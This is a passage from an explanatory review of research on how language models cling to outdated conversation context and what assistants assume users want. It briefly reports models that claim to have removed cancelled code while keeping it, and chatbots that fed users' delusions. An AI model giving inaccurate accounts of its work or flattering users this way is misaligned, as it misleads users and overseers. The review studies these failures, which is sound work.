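A result of 100 means the copied part restores the whole difference, and a negative result means it pushes the model further towards the old value.

| Part copied from the successful run | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Activity in early and middle layers | −0.5 |
| Activity in late layers | 78.1 |
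| Keys of the old values | 49.2 |
| Key of the current value | −21.3 |

The result for late layers suggests that the model settles on a value late, but copying activity from those layers was likely to work anyway, because it is already close to the answer. The result for the old values' keys is more informative. Keys determine how well the old lines match the question, and changing them alone restored about half of the difference, so this match helps cause the wrong answer.

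Guo and colleagues traced individual heads only in Pythia-160M, a very small model from 2023. Removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38.4% of its old-value errors, while removing random heads in the same layers corrected 8.7%.

The researchers also tested when the error develops in this model. Copying in the update's key from a successful run corrected 92.8% of failures if the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7% if the rest of the conversation came first, including a later mention of the old value. In 82 of 121 failures, the model favoured the new value right after the update and switched to the old one only after more text. If large assistants behave similarly, they would be least likely to bring up the finished application right after "all done" and more likely to do so after a few recipes.

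### How old statements add up

Guo and colleagues explain the errors with a deliberately simple model. It has one layer and copies whatever it attends to, so the probability of each answer equals its share of attention. If the current value has score $s_c$ and the $k$ old values have scores $s_1$ to $s_k$, then (leaving out a scaling constant)

$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^{s_c}}{e^{s_c} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j}}$$

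Suppose that the old values all have the same score. The probability of the current value then depends only on how many there are and how far its own score exceeds theirs:

| Lead of the current value's score | One old value | Three old values | Seven old values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 35% | 19% |
| 1 | 73% | 48% | 28% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 51% |

Within each row, the current value's score stays the same, and its probability falls only because the total is split among more old values. To have an even chance against $k$ old values, the current value must score $\ln k$ higher than each of them, or about 1.95 higher when there are seven.

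This simple model fits Qwen's results on the overwrite task quite well. A constant lead of 2 would give accuracies of 79%, 65% and 48% with two, four and eight old values, and Qwen's actual accuracies were 82%, 62% and 45%.

But the model doesn't fully explain the errors, because Qwen always gave its single most likely answer in these experiments. With a lead of 1 and seven old values, the current value has a probability of 28% and each old value only about 10%, so Qwen should still give the current value. An error requires either an old value that scores higher than the current one, which becomes more likely as old values accumulate, or several old statements that support the same wrong answer.

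The grant conversation is a case of the latter. The earlier turns all imply the same status, "still drafting", so attention to any of them supports the same wrong answer. With seven such statements and a lead of 1 for "all done", the simple model gives "submitted" 28% and "still drafting" 72%. Nobody has tested this on finished tasks, and a real assistant does much more than copy. But the model suggests that six turns of work on one task could be harder to override than six values that each replaced the last.

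One might expect the newest statement to get a higher score simply because it is closest. Many models encode position with a method called rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on where they are in the text. For two statements with the same content, the score then depends on the distance $d$ as a sum of waves:

$$\varphi(d) = \sum_b w_b \cos(d\theta_b + \psi_b)$$

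Here $w_b$, $\theta_b$ and $\psi_b$ are the height, frequency and starting point of each wave. The sum of the waves rises and falls with distance, so a closer token does not always score higher. Guo and colleagues give an example with a single wave that repeats every ten tokens. If the current value is one token away and the old value is five away, the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the current value. Moving both five tokens further back reverses the odds, although the two values stay in the same order.

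*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) describes a related problem. The slowest waves change so little between tokens that a head relying on them may be unable to tell neighbouring positions apart. Models can still learn to prefer recent statements, and evidently most do.

### Mentioning the old value again

In half of the CICM dialogues, the user makes a remark near the end about "still thinking about" an old value when comparing options. Qwen2.5-7B then gave an old value 84.8% of the time, compared with 14.5% in the other half. A person might also take that remark to mean that the user was having second thoughts, so Guo and colleagues tried two replacements:

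| Remark near the end (600 dialogues) | Old-value answers, Qwen2.5-7B | Old-value answers, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The user is "still thinking about" the old value | 84.8% | 19.0% |
| The old value was an earlier choice and is "no longer current" | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Neutral text that does not mention the old value | 17.0% | 2.8% |

Most of the original effect therefore came from the ambiguous wording. However, Qwen still returned an old value more often when the user had explicitly called it outdated than when the user had not mentioned it again, although the total number of errors was almost the same in both cases. GPT-4o made fewer errors with the explicit remark than with the neutral text.

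To isolate the effect of the remark's position, the researchers compared 600 pairs of dialogues that differed only in where the "no longer current" remark appeared. Qwen gave an old value 14.8% of the time when the remark came 20 to 32 messages before the question, and 36.7% of the time when it came two to eight messages before. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either version. In a more varied set of 180 dialogues, moving the remark closer raised Qwen's rate from 21.7% to 27.8%, but Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o showed no increase. A nearby mention can clearly bring the error back in one small model, but this may not apply to assistants in general.

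Clearer instructions didn't always help either. The researchers reworded the question to say that later mentions of earlier choices were not updates. In dialogues with the ambiguous remark, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 79.7% to 88.7% but lowered Qwen's from 12.3% to 7.3%. They suggest that the phrase "earlier choices" may have made the old values more prominent for Qwen.

This could matter for finished tasks. A user who writes "I finished the application" reports that the task is over, but mentioning the application again just before the reply might also draw attention back to the earlier turns about it. This inference is untested, and GPT-4o's results point the other way, since an explicit statement that something was outdated removed its old-value errors. Researchers could test the inference by ending the same grant conversation with either "all done" or "I finished the application"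 and comparing how often the reply treats the task as open.

The closest existing evidence concerns instructions not to mention something. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine open models not to mention a particular word, followed the instruction with up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured how likely the models were to produce the word. Most of the models were more likely to produce it soon after the instruction than after the longest stretches of text, though GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no such effect. Naming the word may have been enough to cause the effect, because the comparison did not include prompts that mentioned the word without forbidding it. The effect of naming something is what matters for the grant example. But these models were small or old, and a higher probability for one word is very different from a whole reply that gets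 the user's situation wrong.

A user can also bring back an old situation by asking a question that presupposes it. In one case Chao and colleagues examined, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin, and an assistant with a memory system recognised the move when asked about it directly. When the user then asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, the system ranked the old Seattle memory first and the best Austin one tenth, and the answer began with advice about Seattle. The question "What should I cook tonight?" doesn't presuppose an old situation, but if the assistant's reply includes "so you can get back to the application", it adds a new mention of the old situation to the transcript, right before the user's next message.

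### Which old value comes back

Psychologists call it proactive interference when something a person learned earlier disrupts their memory of something newer. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts a standard test of this for language models. The model reads a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "landform", and then has to give the latest value of each. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, each doubling lowered accuracy by roughly the same amount.

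They also kept the length of the stream fixed and varied only how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two categories, but its accuracy was below 5% with all 46. The number of values a model has to keep apart therefore matters separately from the length of the stream, although reporting 46 values also requires a longer answer.

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models a similar stream and asked for either the first value or the latest one. Every model did better overall at recalling the first value, whereas people in comparable experiments usually forget older material more readily. The gap varied a lot. On a scale where a perfect score is about 188, OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 on first values and 22.0 on latest values, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 and 170.3. A strong bias towards early information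 is therefore not inevitable in this type of model.

The studies disagree about which old value replaces the current one. In Guo and colleagues' overwrite task, Qwen2.5-7B favoured the most recent old value, which accounted for all 54 old-value errors when there were two old values, 92 of 113 when there were four, and 72 of 164 when there were eight. Wang and Sun also found that when there were few updates, the wrong answers were values from just before the current one. With many updates, a large share of the errors came from the beginning of the stream, and models increasingly gave values that had never appeared.

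Chattaraj and Raj report almost the reverse. With three values per category, wrong answers came mostly from the start of the stream, at an average position of 0.12 on a scale from first to last. With more updates, the average moved towards the middle, as it would if the wrong answers were random choices among many old values. Their evidence for a bias towards the earliest values therefore comes mainly from short streams, where the other two studies found a bias towards recent ones.

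Guo and colleagues may have got a different result because their lists repeatedly updated only one variable. Task differences do not explain why the other two studies disagree, since both used 46 interleaved categories. That disagreement may come from the choice of models or the scoring, but no study has settled the question. The answer would affect what to look for in the grant conversation, because a bias towards recent statements would bring back the impact paragraph the user had just been revising, while a bias towards early ones would bring back the original request to draft an application.

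### Redirecting attention

If attention to old values causes the error, shifting that attention to the current value should correct it. Guo and colleagues tested this by changing the scores in selected heads just before the answer. They added a number $\beta$ to the current value's scores and subtracted it from the old values' scores, which multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by $e^{2\beta}$. In the example with seven old values and equal scores, $\beta = 2$ would raise the current value's share from 12.5% to about 89%.

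They call this attention routing. In its better version, the program chose $\beta$ separately for each dialogue. The researchers compared it with a plain reminder, which inserted the current value into the conversation just before the question. Each model answered 960 test dialogues:

| Model | Unchanged | Attention routing | Plain reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
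| Llama 3.2 3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 68.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 82.8% |

Routing kept at least 98% of the answers that were already right, and redirecting attention to random positions had almost no effect. These results are good evidence that attention can control which value a model gives. Routing is less convincing as a practical repair, because the plain reminder worked better in two of the five models and needs no access to the model's internals. A simpler version of routing, with the same $\beta$ for every dialogue, raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy only from 40.5% to 41.7%, while the reminder raised it to 98.5%.

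Both methods also depend on a parser, a program that uses fixed rules to find the current and old values in the dialogue. It is given the possible variables and values in advance, along with a rule for ignoring the "still thinking about" remarks. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, such a parser could answer the question by itself. For the grant conversation, someone would need a parser that can identify what "all done" refers to and which parts of six turns no longer apply, which the assistant failed to do.

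*Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) proposes training a small network to find the outdated text instead. The system, SleepGate, flags an earlier entry when a later one looks similar enough to replace it, and the network learns how much to reduce the attention each entry receives. With ten updates, it answered 97.0% of questions correctly, while none of five alternatives reached 18%. But Xie tested it only on a model with 793,000 parameters, thousands of times smaller than the models in the table above. Looking for similar entries also suits cases where one value replaces another, and may miss a message like "All done", which bears little resemblance to the paragraph about a budget that it makes outdated.

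Wang and Sun found that telling a model to forget all earlier updates to a category improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and the remaining errors clustered around the instruction. Making the task look finished helped much more. To do this, they inserted a question about the current values, an invented answer from the assistant, and a new user message that started a fresh list. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45.

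A clear boundary between tasks might therefore help more than a request to forget, and a chat product could insert one when the user says a task is finished. But Wang and Sun's break works by weakening everything before it, which in the grant conversation would include the mention of the user's nut allergy.

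## Withdrawn instructions that keep being followed, and how a finished task differs

In tests of stale binding, the user always supplies a new value. Withdrawing an instruction without replacing it is closer to saying "all done". Models sometimes keep following the withdrawn instruction, which is called revocation inertia, or relapse. *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding assistant to define a helper function named `audit_log` in every program. The user cancels the requirement after a few tasks, but the assistant is still defining the function several turns later.

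### Cancelled requirements in code

To measure relapse, Zhu built RELAPSE-Code, a benchmark based on 67 short Python problems. The user sets a problem and then adds two, five or eight requirements of the same kind, each for one extra helper function with a particular name. The functions can be empty, so they have no bearing on the solution. The user then cancels the second requirement by name and asks for lean code. In half of the conversations with a cancellation, unrelated requests come between the requirements and the cancellation. The model writes a single answer at the end, and a program checks whether the code still defines the cancelled function. The table gives the share of answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, that did:

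| Helper functions requested | Cancelled at once | Cancelled after unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 23.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 40.3% |

Qwen3-8B generally followed instructions, meeting 98.3% of the requirements that still applied. Two stronger models never relapsed, Qwen3-Max in 600 answers and Kimi K2.7 Code in 594. Current frontier assistants would therefore probably make few mistakes on a plain cancellation like this one.

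It is less clear why the rate climbs with the number of requirements. When the user cancels one of eight, the other seven still apply and look almost identical, so the model has to single out one name and may continue the pattern instead. The design doesn't separate this from a general effect of having more instructions. "All done" ends the whole application and leaves no similar requests in force, which should make it easier to act on. However, the conversations in RELAPSE-Code contain no assistant replies before the final answer, while the grant conversation contains many drafts the assistant wrote.

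In Zhu's tests, the relapse rate was 23.3% right after the cancellation and had barely changed up to eight turns later. In Guo and colleagues' tests on the tiny Pythia model, however, most errors appeared only after more text followed the update. This difference may be because that text mentioned the old value again, while Zhu's filler was neutral.

Some of the failed answers looked compliant. One included a cancelled function next to the comment "This was removed as per the latest instruction". In another, the model defined the function and then told the user it had been left out. An assistant could likewise congratulate the user on submitting the application and then recommend a fast dinner so they can get back to working on it. A correct acknowledgement is therefore poor evidence that the rest of the reply is right.

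### Keeping a record of what no longer applies

Zhu's repair system, ReBIND, keeps a ledger of the user's requirements. Each entry holds a requirement's wording, its history, and a program that checks whether an answer meets it. When the user cancels a requirement, ReBIND marks the entry with a tombstone, a record that the instruction once applied and no longer does. Before the model answers, ReBIND compiles the task and a numbered list of the requirements still in force into one specification, which the model receives in place of the conversation.

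With the compiled specification, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-Max relapsed in none of 2,968 answers, as expected, since the cancelled requirement was no longer in their input. The result confirms that the old wording causes the relapse. In a separate comparison, Zhu let Qwen3-8B retry after an automatic check of its answer. The relapse rate was 25.0% when the check had no information about cancellations and 2.5% when it did. Most of the benefit thus comes from the information that the requirement has ended, and compiling removes the few remaining relapses.

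Zhu also tested whether a single added sentence would help:

| What the model received | Answers that relapsed |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 13.5% |
| The conversation and an irrelevant reminder about document numbering | 14.0% |
| The conversation and a reminder that the user has revoked the requirement | 8.7% |
| The conversation and a reminder that the function is unnecessary, with an instruction to define only the helpers still required | 4.7% |
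| The compiled specification | 0% |

The irrelevant reminder, which served as a placebo, had no detectable effect, so the plain tombstone reminder probably worked because of its meaning and not merely because it added text near the end. The evidence for this reminder is modest, with a p-value of 0.041 for its advantage over no reminder and 0.083 under a stricter check. The tombstone reminder reduced relapse even though it named the cancelled function once more, which is some evidence against the idea that naming a finished task brings it back.

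The reminders lowered the score for correct code by at most about one percentage point. Compiling lowered it by 3.4 points, and 6.0% of the compiled answers were not valid code, compared with 0.2% for the plain conversation. ReBIND also used about 1.5 times as many tokens per finished task. All the model calls in the study cost $17.87 in total.

ReBIND would be harder to use in an ordinary chat. The requirements in RELAPSE-Code have fixed wording, and annotators matched each one to its checking program in advance. In the grant conversation, ReBIND would have the same difficulty as Guo and colleagues' parser. There is also no simple program that can check whether a dinner suggestion assumes a busy evening.

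One part of the system would transfer more easily. To measure how much a requirement $C$ affects the answers, ReBIND generates some answers from the full specification $S$ and others from a copy in which neutral text of the same length replaces $C$:

$$B_C = P(\text{answer meets } C \mid S) - P(\text{answer meets } C \mid S \ominus C)$$

Here $S \ominus C$ is the edited copy. An estimate from this procedure predicted which conversations would later relapse. Given one conversation that relapsed and one that didn't, the estimate ranks them correctly 89.7% of the time. Each diagnosis needed about 21 samples, which is too much computation for every message but practical for research. In the grant example, replacing the six drafting turns with neutral text would be a more controlled version of the deletion test suggested earlier.

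### Dropping too much

An assistant can keep old material too long or discard it too readily. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests for both mistakes with ICF-Bench, a set of about 2,000 conversations. It defines in-context forgetting as ignoring interfering information in a conversation while keeping what is useful, without any retraining. Models did well when conversations had no interfering information but much worse when they did. Models that were better at remembering were not better at forgetting, so a strong score on a memory test doesn't guarantee that an assistant will let a finished task go.

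*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) studies what happens to a conclusion when the user withdraws one of the reasons for it. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer is still B, now because B has the highest score.

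Ten open models all got the first question right. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Qwen3-14B was an extreme case, scoring 100% and 17.1% respectively. When the models reasoned briefly before answering, their average for answers that should stay the same rose to 74.5%. The same imbalance appeared in two sets of logic problems, but not in a set about tracking the locations of people and objects, in which models were slightly worse at changing their answers. The tendency to drop too much therefore depends on the task.

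Models may have erred because they treated a candidate who had lost priority as disqualified and compared only the others, as some of their written reasoning suggests. They might also have taken the withdrawal as a hint that their first answer was wrong, which would resemble sycophancy, but Park and colleagues did not test that. Instructions to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on unchanged answers by only 3.2 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning on the same kind of problem raised it by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the dataset, but training on the candidate task added only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other datasets.

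The same thing can happen in the grant conversation. Suppose the user had also mentioned, while drafting, that they have to leave for a night shift at eight. They would then have two reasons to want a quick dinner, and "all done" would remove only one. The assistant should still suggest a quick recipe, and switching to a slow risotto would be the error Park and colleagues describe. In their study, however, users named exactly what they were withdrawing and the models chose from a few possible answers, so the results may differ for open-ended replies to less explicit updates.

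### Updates that arrive in the middle of a reply

With a voice assistant, the user can announce a change while the assistant is still speaking. *EchoChain* (Modi, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four voice models on 200 conversations with such interruptions. A language model wrote the user's side, a speech program voiced it, and the interruption came a fixed time after the assistant began to speak. Human annotators then wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, and a model had to meet all of them to pass. Grok Voice Agent passed 48.5% of the conversations, GPT-realtime 45.0%, Amazon Nova Sonic 2 26.5% and Gemini Live 16.5%.

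Modi and colleagues sorted the 527 failures into three main types:

- In *contextual inertia*, with 182 cases, the assistant carries on as before or applies the update wrongly. In one example, it acknowledges that the user must avoid caffeine and then recommends a drink that contains it.
- In *interruption amnesia*, with 202 cases, the assistant loses something established earlier, such as a request to give times in two time zones.
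- In *objective displacement*, with 131 cases, the assistant answers the interruption and never completes the original request.

The pass rates are for difficult cases, because a conversation entered the benchmark only after an automatic check had flagged a failure. When Modi and colleagues let the assistant finish before delivering the same update, failures on 48 conversations fell from 92 to 55 out of 192 replies. They attribute the difference to the interruption, but some of the drop would probably have happened on any second attempt, because the conversations were chosen partly for having failed.

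In the grant example, the user said "All done" between replies, so the run without interruptions is the closer comparison. Contextual inertia matches the pasta reply fairly well, as the assistant is told that the situation has changed but still acts on the old one. Objective displacement shows why a simple rule of always moving on to the latest message wouldn't fix this. An assistant following that rule would handle the dinner question correctly but would fail a user who interrupts with "also" and wants both things done.

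### Earlier tasks that disturb later ones

The user in the grant example finishes one task and starts another. Gupta and colleagues' early study, described above, found that irrelevant history could lower accuracy on the next task. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested newer models on conversations where the user's goal develops. They took problems with known answers and wrote earlier turns leading up to them. In these turns, the user reveals details gradually, revises details, or completes a related task and moves on, for example from finding a restaurant to booking it. The last turn always arrives at the original problem, so the original answer key still applies.

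After two changes of each kind, GPT-5.5's accuracy on maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 98.0% to 82.0%. On database queries, GPT-5.5 fell from 80% to 71% and Gemini from 75% to 72%. These results combine all three kinds of change, so the effect of switching tasks can't be separated from the others. Tack and colleagues also varied the number of each kind separately on the maths problems, and accuracy fell steadily as the number rose. When the task switches in their conversations, some details still apply to the new task. The dinner question shares almost nothing with the application, and it has no single correct answer that a leftover detail could make wrong.

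The assistant's own replies about an earlier task can also cause errors later. When users revealed maths problems over several turns, accuracy fell, and Huang and colleagues recovered part of the loss by removing the assistant's earlier replies. In some of the failures, the model had invented a detail in one turn and relied on it in later ones. Similarly, if the assistant had written "with the deadline tomorrow" in an early draft of its advice, it could keep relying on that invented deadline after the application was finished.

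A model can recognise a change of topic and still treat earlier turns as relevant. In the spliced conversations that Sinha and colleagues built, GPT-4o-mini identified topic changes in personal chats fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.81, yet it listed earlier turns as relevant at every change. Most models were worse at spotting changes that came later in the conversation, although reasoning models declined more slowly. These results probably overstate the problem for personal chats, because the scoring treats everything before a change of topic as irrelevant, including details like the nut allergy.

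### How "finished" differs from "changed" and "withdrawn"

The difference is easiest to see in terms of what each statement removes. Zhu calls the set of requirements in force at a given turn the net state. Extending this to everything the assistant takes to be true of the user's situation, and writing it as $N_t$, the three kinds of update are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{changed:} \quad & N_t = (N_{t-1} \setminus \{c\}) \cup \{c'\} \\
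\text{withdrawn:} \quad & N_t = N_{t-1} \setminus \{c\} \\
\text{finished:} \quad & N_t = (N_{t-1} \setminus D) \cup \{\text{the task is complete}\}
\end{aligned}$$

A user who changes something names the old item $c$, or at least makes it obvious, and supplies the new item $c'$, while a user who withdraws something just names $c$. When a user finishes a task, they report only that it is done, and the assistant has to work out $D$, the set of everything that held only because the task was open. Anything that also held for another reason is not in $D$, as the night shift example showed.

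For the grant application, "Submitted it an hour ago, all done" has these consequences:

| What the assistant might have assumed while drafting | After the message |
|---|---|
| The application still needs work | False, because the user said so |
| The user wants edits to the impact paragraph | Almost certainly false |
| The application's deadline limits the user's time | Almost certainly false |
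| Replies should follow the funder's word limit and formal style | No longer applies |
| The user has little time this evening | Unknown, since the application is no longer a reason to think so |
| The user is stressed | Unknown; relief, tiredness and worry about the result are all possible |
| The aims and budget are as drafted | Still true of the submitted version, which the user may ask about |
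| The user has a nut allergy | Still true |

The first four rows are fairly safe inferences. The rows about time and mood are less safe, because the message removes a reason for the old assumption without establishing its opposite. An assistant that replaces "busy" with "free all evening", or "stressed" with "relieved", avoids stale context but over-accommodates. It needs neither the old assumption nor its opposite, since a recipe with no comment on the user's evening is a good answer. The assistant has to work out what finishing the task implies only if its reply depends on it.

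A user may also have finished only part of a task, as with the budget table mentioned earlier, and even "all done" on its own might refer only to the section under discussion. In the example, "submitted it" shows that the whole application is finished. A user who instead writes "I've given up on the application" has also stopped working on it, but isn't waiting for a decision and has no submitted version to refer to.

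Completion may be temporary too. If a reviewer asks for revisions three weeks later, the application is an open task again, and the old aims, budget and drafts become useful. This is a good reason to keep the record of a finished task and mark its status, as Zhu does with cancelled requirements, rather than delete it. A suitable tombstone might read, "The user submitted the grant application today and has asked for nothing further on it." Zhu's most effective reminder also told the model what to do instead, so a second version could add, "Answer new questions without assuming that the user is still working on it." Researchers could test both versions against an irrelevant note of the same length.

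The user in this example states that the task is over. Without such a statement, an agent has to recognise completion for itself, and some agents don't. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes AI agents that carry out tasks in simulated environments and should report when they succeed. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 attempts but failed to close the task properly in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around. Gemini 3.1 Pro had only four such failures. The Replit agent mentioned earlier may have had the same problem or may still have been following an old instruction, but the forum post doesn't establish which.

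### Tests of implied updates

Most of the studies so far used explicit updates. The best evidence on implied ones comes from STALE, the benchmark by Chao and colleagues. It leaves out announced changes, so it can't test whether a model accepts that the application is finished. But it tests whether a model draws further conclusions from a new fact, which most entries in the table above require.

Half of the cases concern a single attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the other half, which Chao and colleagues call propagated conflicts, a change in one attribute undermines an assumption about another. If a user who cycles to work says they have broken a leg, the assistant should stop planning around cycling for a while, even though the message doesn't mention it. Similarly, a user who writes "submitted" is indirectly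 giving information about their evening.

Chao and colleagues asked about each case in three ways. A direct question asks whether the old assumption still holds. A misleading question takes it for granted, such as a request for a bicycle maintenance plan because the user rides every day. An ordinary request mentions neither the old fact nor the new one, as in "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?" The table gives the share of correct answers for two models from early 2026:

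| Kind of question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same attribute | Gemini 3.1 Pro, propagated | GPT-5.4, same attribute | GPT-5.4, propagated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| Misleading | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |

"What should I cook tonight?" is an ordinary request and the relevant conflict is propagated, so the figures of 55% and 17% are the nearest match. Gemini often identified an outdated assumption when asked about it directly but failed to correct for it in an ordinary reply, which is another reason not to rely on direct questions as a test.

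The grant example should be easier than the cases in STALE. STALE places the two facts in separate conversations within a history of up to 150,000 tokens, whereas "all done" and the dinner question are in the same message. Chao and colleagues also rejected cases in which the conflict was too obvious. STALE's scoring requires a reply to show awareness of the user's new situation, while a good dinner suggestion doesn't need to mention the application.

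They also examined attention in two Qwen3.5 models. When answering, the models attended clearly to both the old conversation and the new one. But they attended only weakly to the old conversation while reading the new one, so there was little sign that they revised the old assumption at that point. When they answered ordinary requests correctly, they tended to attend relatively more to the new conversation. The analysis used at most 20 cases per group and can't establish a cause, but it fits Dokme and Heck's account, in which a model adds new information to the old and chooses between them only when it writes the reply. If so, an assistant that reads "all done" doesn't discard what it read earlier about the deadline, the edits and the busy evening, and has to reject each of them again whenever a later reply could draw on them.

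## What assistants assume a user wants

Some wrong assumptions in a reply don't come from earlier turns, such as the assumption that anyone who asks what to cook is in a hurry. People rarely say what kind of answer they want, so assistants have to fill in the gaps themselves. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, tested whether models flatter and reassure people because they assume that people have come for reassurance. ("Assumption" is the researchers' shorthand, and they don't claim that models hold beliefs as people do.)

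### Asking a model about its user

The simplest way to find out what a model assumes about a user is to ask it. In the open-ended version of a method called Verbalized Assumptions, the prompt tells the model to infer its three most likely "mental models" of the user, each with a name, a description and a probability, and then write its reply. In one test message, a user who had parked in spaces reserved for expectant mothers asked whether this was such a big deal. GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 to the user being annoyed at reserved spaces they saw as needless, 0.3 to the user seeking justification and 0.2 to the user resenting social rules.

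Cheng and colleagues collected answers of this kind from six models, using 500 messages from each of six datasets. In the three datasets that contain requests for personal advice or accounts of conflicts, "validation" appeared in 26% of the assumptions, and "seeking validation" was the most common word pair, in 12% to 16% of responses. In WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, "validation" appeared in only 2% of the assumptions, and the most common pair was "creative writing".

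The models assume that users want validation mostly when they ask about their own feelings or conduct, and that guess is often reasonable. A question about dinner is more like the WildChat messages.

The models' guesses were only moderately good. For 90 messages, crowdworkers saw the explanations that a model had ranked first, fifth and tenth, and picked the best one. They chose the top-ranked explanation more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test was hard because all three explanations were usually plausible.

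### Nine assumptions, scored from 0 to 1

Free text is hard to compare, so the structured version has the model score nine statements about the user. Five come from a psychological classification of the support people look for, and the researchers added four that they expected to affect sycophancy. The table gives average scores for WildChat and for posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on who was at fault. In the posts used here, voters had found the poster at fault.

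| Assumption about the user | Expected effect on sycophancy | Conflict posts | Ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants emotional support | More | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Wants company | More | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Wants to belong to a group | More | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Wants validation | More | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Is right | More | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Knows more about the situation than the model | More | 0.74 | 0.54 |
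| Wants information and guidance | Less | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Wants practical help | Less | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Wants an objective view | Less | 0.63 | 0.58 |

On the conflict posts, the models scored the wish for information slightly higher than the wish for validation. They apparently assume people want advice as well as comfort, and these posts differ from ordinary chats mainly in the scores for emotional wants.

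The scores can also change during a conversation. Cheng and colleagues applied the method to eight real transcripts, each with more than 500 turns, from six people who had suffered serious harm after chatbots encouraged their delusions. The scores expected to increase sycophancy rose over these conversations when GPT-4o or Gemini did the scoring, but fell when Llama 3.3 70B did.

### ELEPHANT's measures of social sycophancy

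Linking assumptions to behaviour requires a way to score the replies. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, introduced a benchmark called ELEPHANT for this purpose. It builds on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image that a person tries to maintain in front of others. A reply can protect someone's face by affirming them or by avoiding any imposition on them, and ELEPHANT treats social sycophancy as doing this too much. The first version measured five behaviours. The work on assumptions uses three measures:

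- *Validation* means comforting the user or affirming their feelings and perspective.
- *Indirectness* means hedging or offering vague suggestions in place of a clear statement.
- *Framing* means accepting the premise of a question even if it may be flawed. In one example, a longboarder who has had several bad falls asks how to become fearless, and the reply gives tips without asking whether some fear might be sensible.

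In the usual form of the ELEPHANT benchmark, a language model scores each reply 1 or 0 on each measure. The benchmark also tests for moral sycophancy, using pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides (*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, 2026).

The original study tested eight models, all from early 2025 or before, on open-ended advice questions. The models gave emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They used indirect language in 87% of replies (20% for people) and accepted the user's framing in 90% (60% for people).

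These gaps are large, but the validation measure has a weakness. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object that ELEPHANT scores any acknowledgement of feelings as sycophancy, even when the situation calls for warmth. A high score therefore shows that a model comforts people a lot, but not whether it does so too much.

The pasta reply in the grant example would probably score low on all three measures. It offers no comfort, makes a direct suggestion, and contradicts the user's framing that the application is finished. A reply that suggested "something easy, since you must be exhausted" would count as validation. So ELEPHANT can detect some over-accommodation, but it would miss the main error in the example.

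### Changing the assumption inside the model

For the work on assumptions, the researchers replaced ELEPHANT's yes-or-no scores with ratings from 1 to 5. Models that assumed a stronger wish for emotional support gave more validating replies (rank correlation 0.62), and models that assumed the user was right accepted the user's framing more (0.47). These correlations don't establish that the assumptions caused the replies, because a distressed message could produce both the assumption and the comfort.

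To test for a causal link, Cheng and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged a model's internal activity over all the words of a prompt, at one layer, and fitted a probe to predict the score for one assumption:

$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{v}^\top \bar{\mathbf{h}} + b$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activity, $\mathbf{v}$ holds the probe's weights, $b$ is a constant and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted score. There were 63 probes because several models supplied the scores. The probes ranked a high-scoring prompt above a low-scoring one 81% to 85% of the time in the larger model and 72% to 81% in the smaller one. Adding "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" gave a higher reading than adding the opposite instruction, and similar pairs of instructions shifted the readings in the expected direction for all but two of the probes.

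The weights $\mathbf{v}$ also define a direction in the model's activity, which the researchers used for steering:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{steered}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

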